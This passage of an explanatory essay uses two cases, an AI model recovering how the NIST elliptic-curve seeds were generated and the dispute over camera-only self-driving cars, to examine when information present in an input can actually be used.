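The second case concerns cryptography. In 2000, the US standards agency NIST published a set of elliptic curves, equations that many websites and programs now use to verify digital signatures. Part of each equation is derived by putting a published number, called a seed, through a hash function, which scrambles its input in a way that is impractical to reverse. Anthropic's *Claude reveals ECDSA curve origins* (2026) explains that the National Security Agency (NSA) supplied the seeds without saying where they came from. Some people suspected that the agency had chosen them to produce curves it could break.

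In *Announcing the $12k NIST Elliptic Curves Seeds Bounty*, Valsorda offered a reward in 2023 for finding the original sentences that were hashed, and nobody succeeded. The main clue, which was wrong, came from Jerry Solinas, who worked at the NSA and recalled hashing a joke along the lines of "Give Bob and Jerry a raise".

In October 2026, an Anthropic employee gave the problem to an internal research version of Claude, which solved it in under half an hour. Faridi (2026), in *Anthropic’s Claude AI Resolves Decades-Old Mystery Of NIST Elliptic Curve Seeds*, reports that the employee didn't mention the theory about a sentence. Claude may still have known of it from training, since people had discussed it publicly for years.

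The seeds came from drand48, a standard random-number function, started with the current time in seconds. Valsorda (2026), in *The NIST Elliptic Curves Seeds Bounty Has Been Claimed*, confirmed this by writing his own version of the procedure:

1. Start drand48 with the time.
2. Take 20 bytes of its output as a candidate seed.
3. Reject the candidate if the resulting curve fails the standard's tests, and try the next 20 bytes.

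For the widely used curve P-256, the starting time was 01:52:34 UTC on 16 August 1997, and the published seed was the 1,842nd candidate.

A rough calculation shows that the search was feasible. The years 1997 and 1998 contain about 63 million seconds, and no published seed on Valsorda's list came later than the 7,026th candidate. Checking every second to that depth means generating about 4.4 × 10¹¹ candidates, which takes under three hours at a billion random bytes per second. A match is practically conclusive because there are about 1.5 × 10⁴⁸ possible 20-byte seeds, and an unrelated seed would match a candidate with a probability of only about 3 × 10⁻³⁷.

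The published seeds had contained this evidence since 2000, but only someone who thought of trying drand48 could use it. Cook (2026), in *Cloud of suspicion lifted from NIST curves*, describes the solution as a lot of brute force, with some cleverness in choosing what to try. People could have run the same search, but they were looking for sentences. Valsorda's explanation is also incomplete, because about half of the seeds that pass the known tests were never published.

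This was one success on one puzzle, so it doesn't show how reliably Claude solves such problems. But it illustrates why the presence of information is a poor guide to when a model will be able to use it. Someone who predicted in 2000 that the seeds' origin would be worked out from the seeds themselves would have been right, but 26 years early. They also couldn't have known that the information was there, because a long random passphrase might have been impossible to recover. With both the seeds and the retinas, the success itself established that the information was present.

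### Camera-only driving

Both sides of the dispute over self-driving cars accept that people can drive using their eyes, but they disagree about what this implies for a car.

Miller's *Seeing Like a Sedan* describes how Tesla argued against lidar at an event in April 2019. Lidar measures distances with laser pulses, and competitors such as Waymo use it alongside cameras and radar. Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, called it "a fool's errand". Andrej Karpathy, then Tesla's head of AI, reminded the audience that they had driven there using vision and their own neural networks. "You were not shooting lasers out of your eyes", he said. He added that people had designed signs, traffic lights and the rest of the road system to be seen.

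If that is right, the cameras already provide the information a car needs, and the remaining problem is extracting it. Tesla expected to solve that problem with data. In 2019, it had over a billion miles of data from customers' cars, compared with about 10 million for Waymo. Its approach was also cheaper. Miller estimates that it added about $2,000 to the cost of a car, while a Waymo might have carried more than $100,000 of sensors and computers.

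John Krafcik, a former chief executive of Waymo, disputes the comparison between a car's cameras and a driver's eyes. Electrek's *Waymo founder John Krafcik* reported his comments in January 2026. He described a car with seven 5-megapixel cameras, all but one wide-angle, and put its effective vision at 20/60 or 20/70, meaning that it has to be 20 feet away to read what a person with normal sight can read at 60 or 70 feet.

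His figure is plausible for the wide-angle cameras. A 5-megapixel image is about 2,600 pixels wide, so a lens that covers 120 degrees gives about 22 pixels per degree. Normal sight corresponds to roughly 60, which makes the camera's vision about 20/55. The same sensor behind a 40-degree lens would give 65 pixels per degree, about as sharp as normal sight. The cameras also cover every direction at once, while people see sharply only near the centre of their gaze. The comparison depends on what the car has to detect and from how far away.

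Glare and darkness can remove information from an image. If the sun drives every pixel in an area to its maximum value, the frame contains no information about a pedestrian in that area. In October 2024, according to Miller, the US road-safety regulator began investigating Tesla's driver-assistance software after four crashes in sun glare, fog or dust, one of which killed a pedestrian. But the frame still shows that the view is blocked, and a competent driver responds by slowing down, so missing information doesn't excuse a crash by itself.

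Having people drive from the car's own video, with the same delay and no direct view of the road, would test the cameras more fairly than having them drive while looking through the windscreen. If they drove safely in all the conditions the car has to handle, that would show the cameras provide enough information for safe driving.

Information in the input contributes to competence only if the software can extract it in time to act on it. In 1995, the German engineer Ernst Dickmanns demonstrated an early camera-only car that drove itself for 95% of a 1,600-kilometre journey. It judged distances by comparing frames taken at different times, so it needed several frames to locate a car that suddenly cut in. It kept moving while it collected those frames, and at 130 kilometres per hour a car travels about 7 metres in a fifth of a second.

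Two fatal crashes involving Tesla's Autopilot, in 2016 and 2019, are harder to classify. Investigators found that the vision system had failed to detect the side of a white lorry against a bright sky. If a person can see the lorry in the recorded frames, the software failed to use information in its input; otherwise, the camera may not have captured that information.

**Whether training rewards it.** The way Tesla improves its software fits this condition well. Its engineers look for situations the software handles badly, collect similar examples from customers' cars, and retrain. This gives rare situations more weight than they would have in a random sample of driving. Karpathy argued that lidar is "a crutch" that gives a false sense of progress. Networks tend to neglect a harder feature when an easier one is enough, so a car trained with lidar might learn less from its cameras. That would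 matter most when the lidar failed, and training on examples without lidar could reduce the problem.

Dmitri Dolgov, co-chief executive of Waymo, concedes more to Tesla than Krafcik does. In a 2026 talk reported in Slashdot's *Waymo CEO Explains Why Camera-Only Self-Driving Falls Short*, he accepted human drivers as a "proof of existence" that driving by sight is possible, and called cameras a reasonable choice for assisting a driver or roughly matching one. But he said that if the goal is full autonomy that is much safer than human driving, the safety curve with weak sensing "flattens out way too early".

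In the terms of information theory, Dolgov is claiming that cameras leave a minimum error rate that more training can't remove. Let *C* be the camera input, *L* the input from lidar and radar, and *Y* the correct driving decision. Then

*I*(*C*, *L*; *Y*) = *I*(*C*; *Y*) + *I*(*L*; *Y* | *C*).

The last term can't be negative, so adding sensors never reduces the information available. The dispute is over whether that term is large enough, in the situations that cause crashes, to justify the cost. Dolgov thinks it is, partly because the sensors have different weaknesses and a leaf can cover a camera.

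Both sides could be right about different levels of safety. Suppose, using invented numbers, that over some distance human drivers cause 100 serious crashes, 80 through inattention or bad judgement and 20 because they couldn't see enough. A camera-only car that sees as well as people do, and is never inattentive or wrong in its judgement, would cause 20, making it five times as safe as human drivers. But if the public will accept only 5 crashes, better software won't be enough unless the car also avoids situations where it can't see enough.

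Crash records can't easily show how much the sensors contribute, because Waymo and Tesla also differ in their software, maps and choice of roads. Waymo carries passengers with nobody at the wheel, while Tesla sells software that a human driver has to supervise, so Tesla's record depends partly on its customers' attention. Electrek reported in January 2026 that Tesla's robotaxis in Austin had a high crash rate even with safety monitors still on board, but Electrek's editor openly sides with Krafcik.

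The argument from human eyes has also been unreliable for predicting when cars will drive themselves. In 2019, Musk predicted that over a million Teslas would have complete self-driving by mid-2020. Miller found that this still hadn't happened by late 2025. The delay doesn't show whether cameras are enough, since a car with adequate cameras could take years to learn to drive.

Researchers could learn more by training the same driving system on the same recorded journeys, once with all the sensors and once with cameras alone, and repeating this with more and more data. If the camera-only version kept improving and caught up, the difficulty would have been extracting the information from the images, as Tesla says. If it levelled off at a higher error rate even with larger models and better training, that would support Dolgov's view. The test journeys would need plenty of glare, fog and darkness,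 because the two versions might perform equally well on a clear day.
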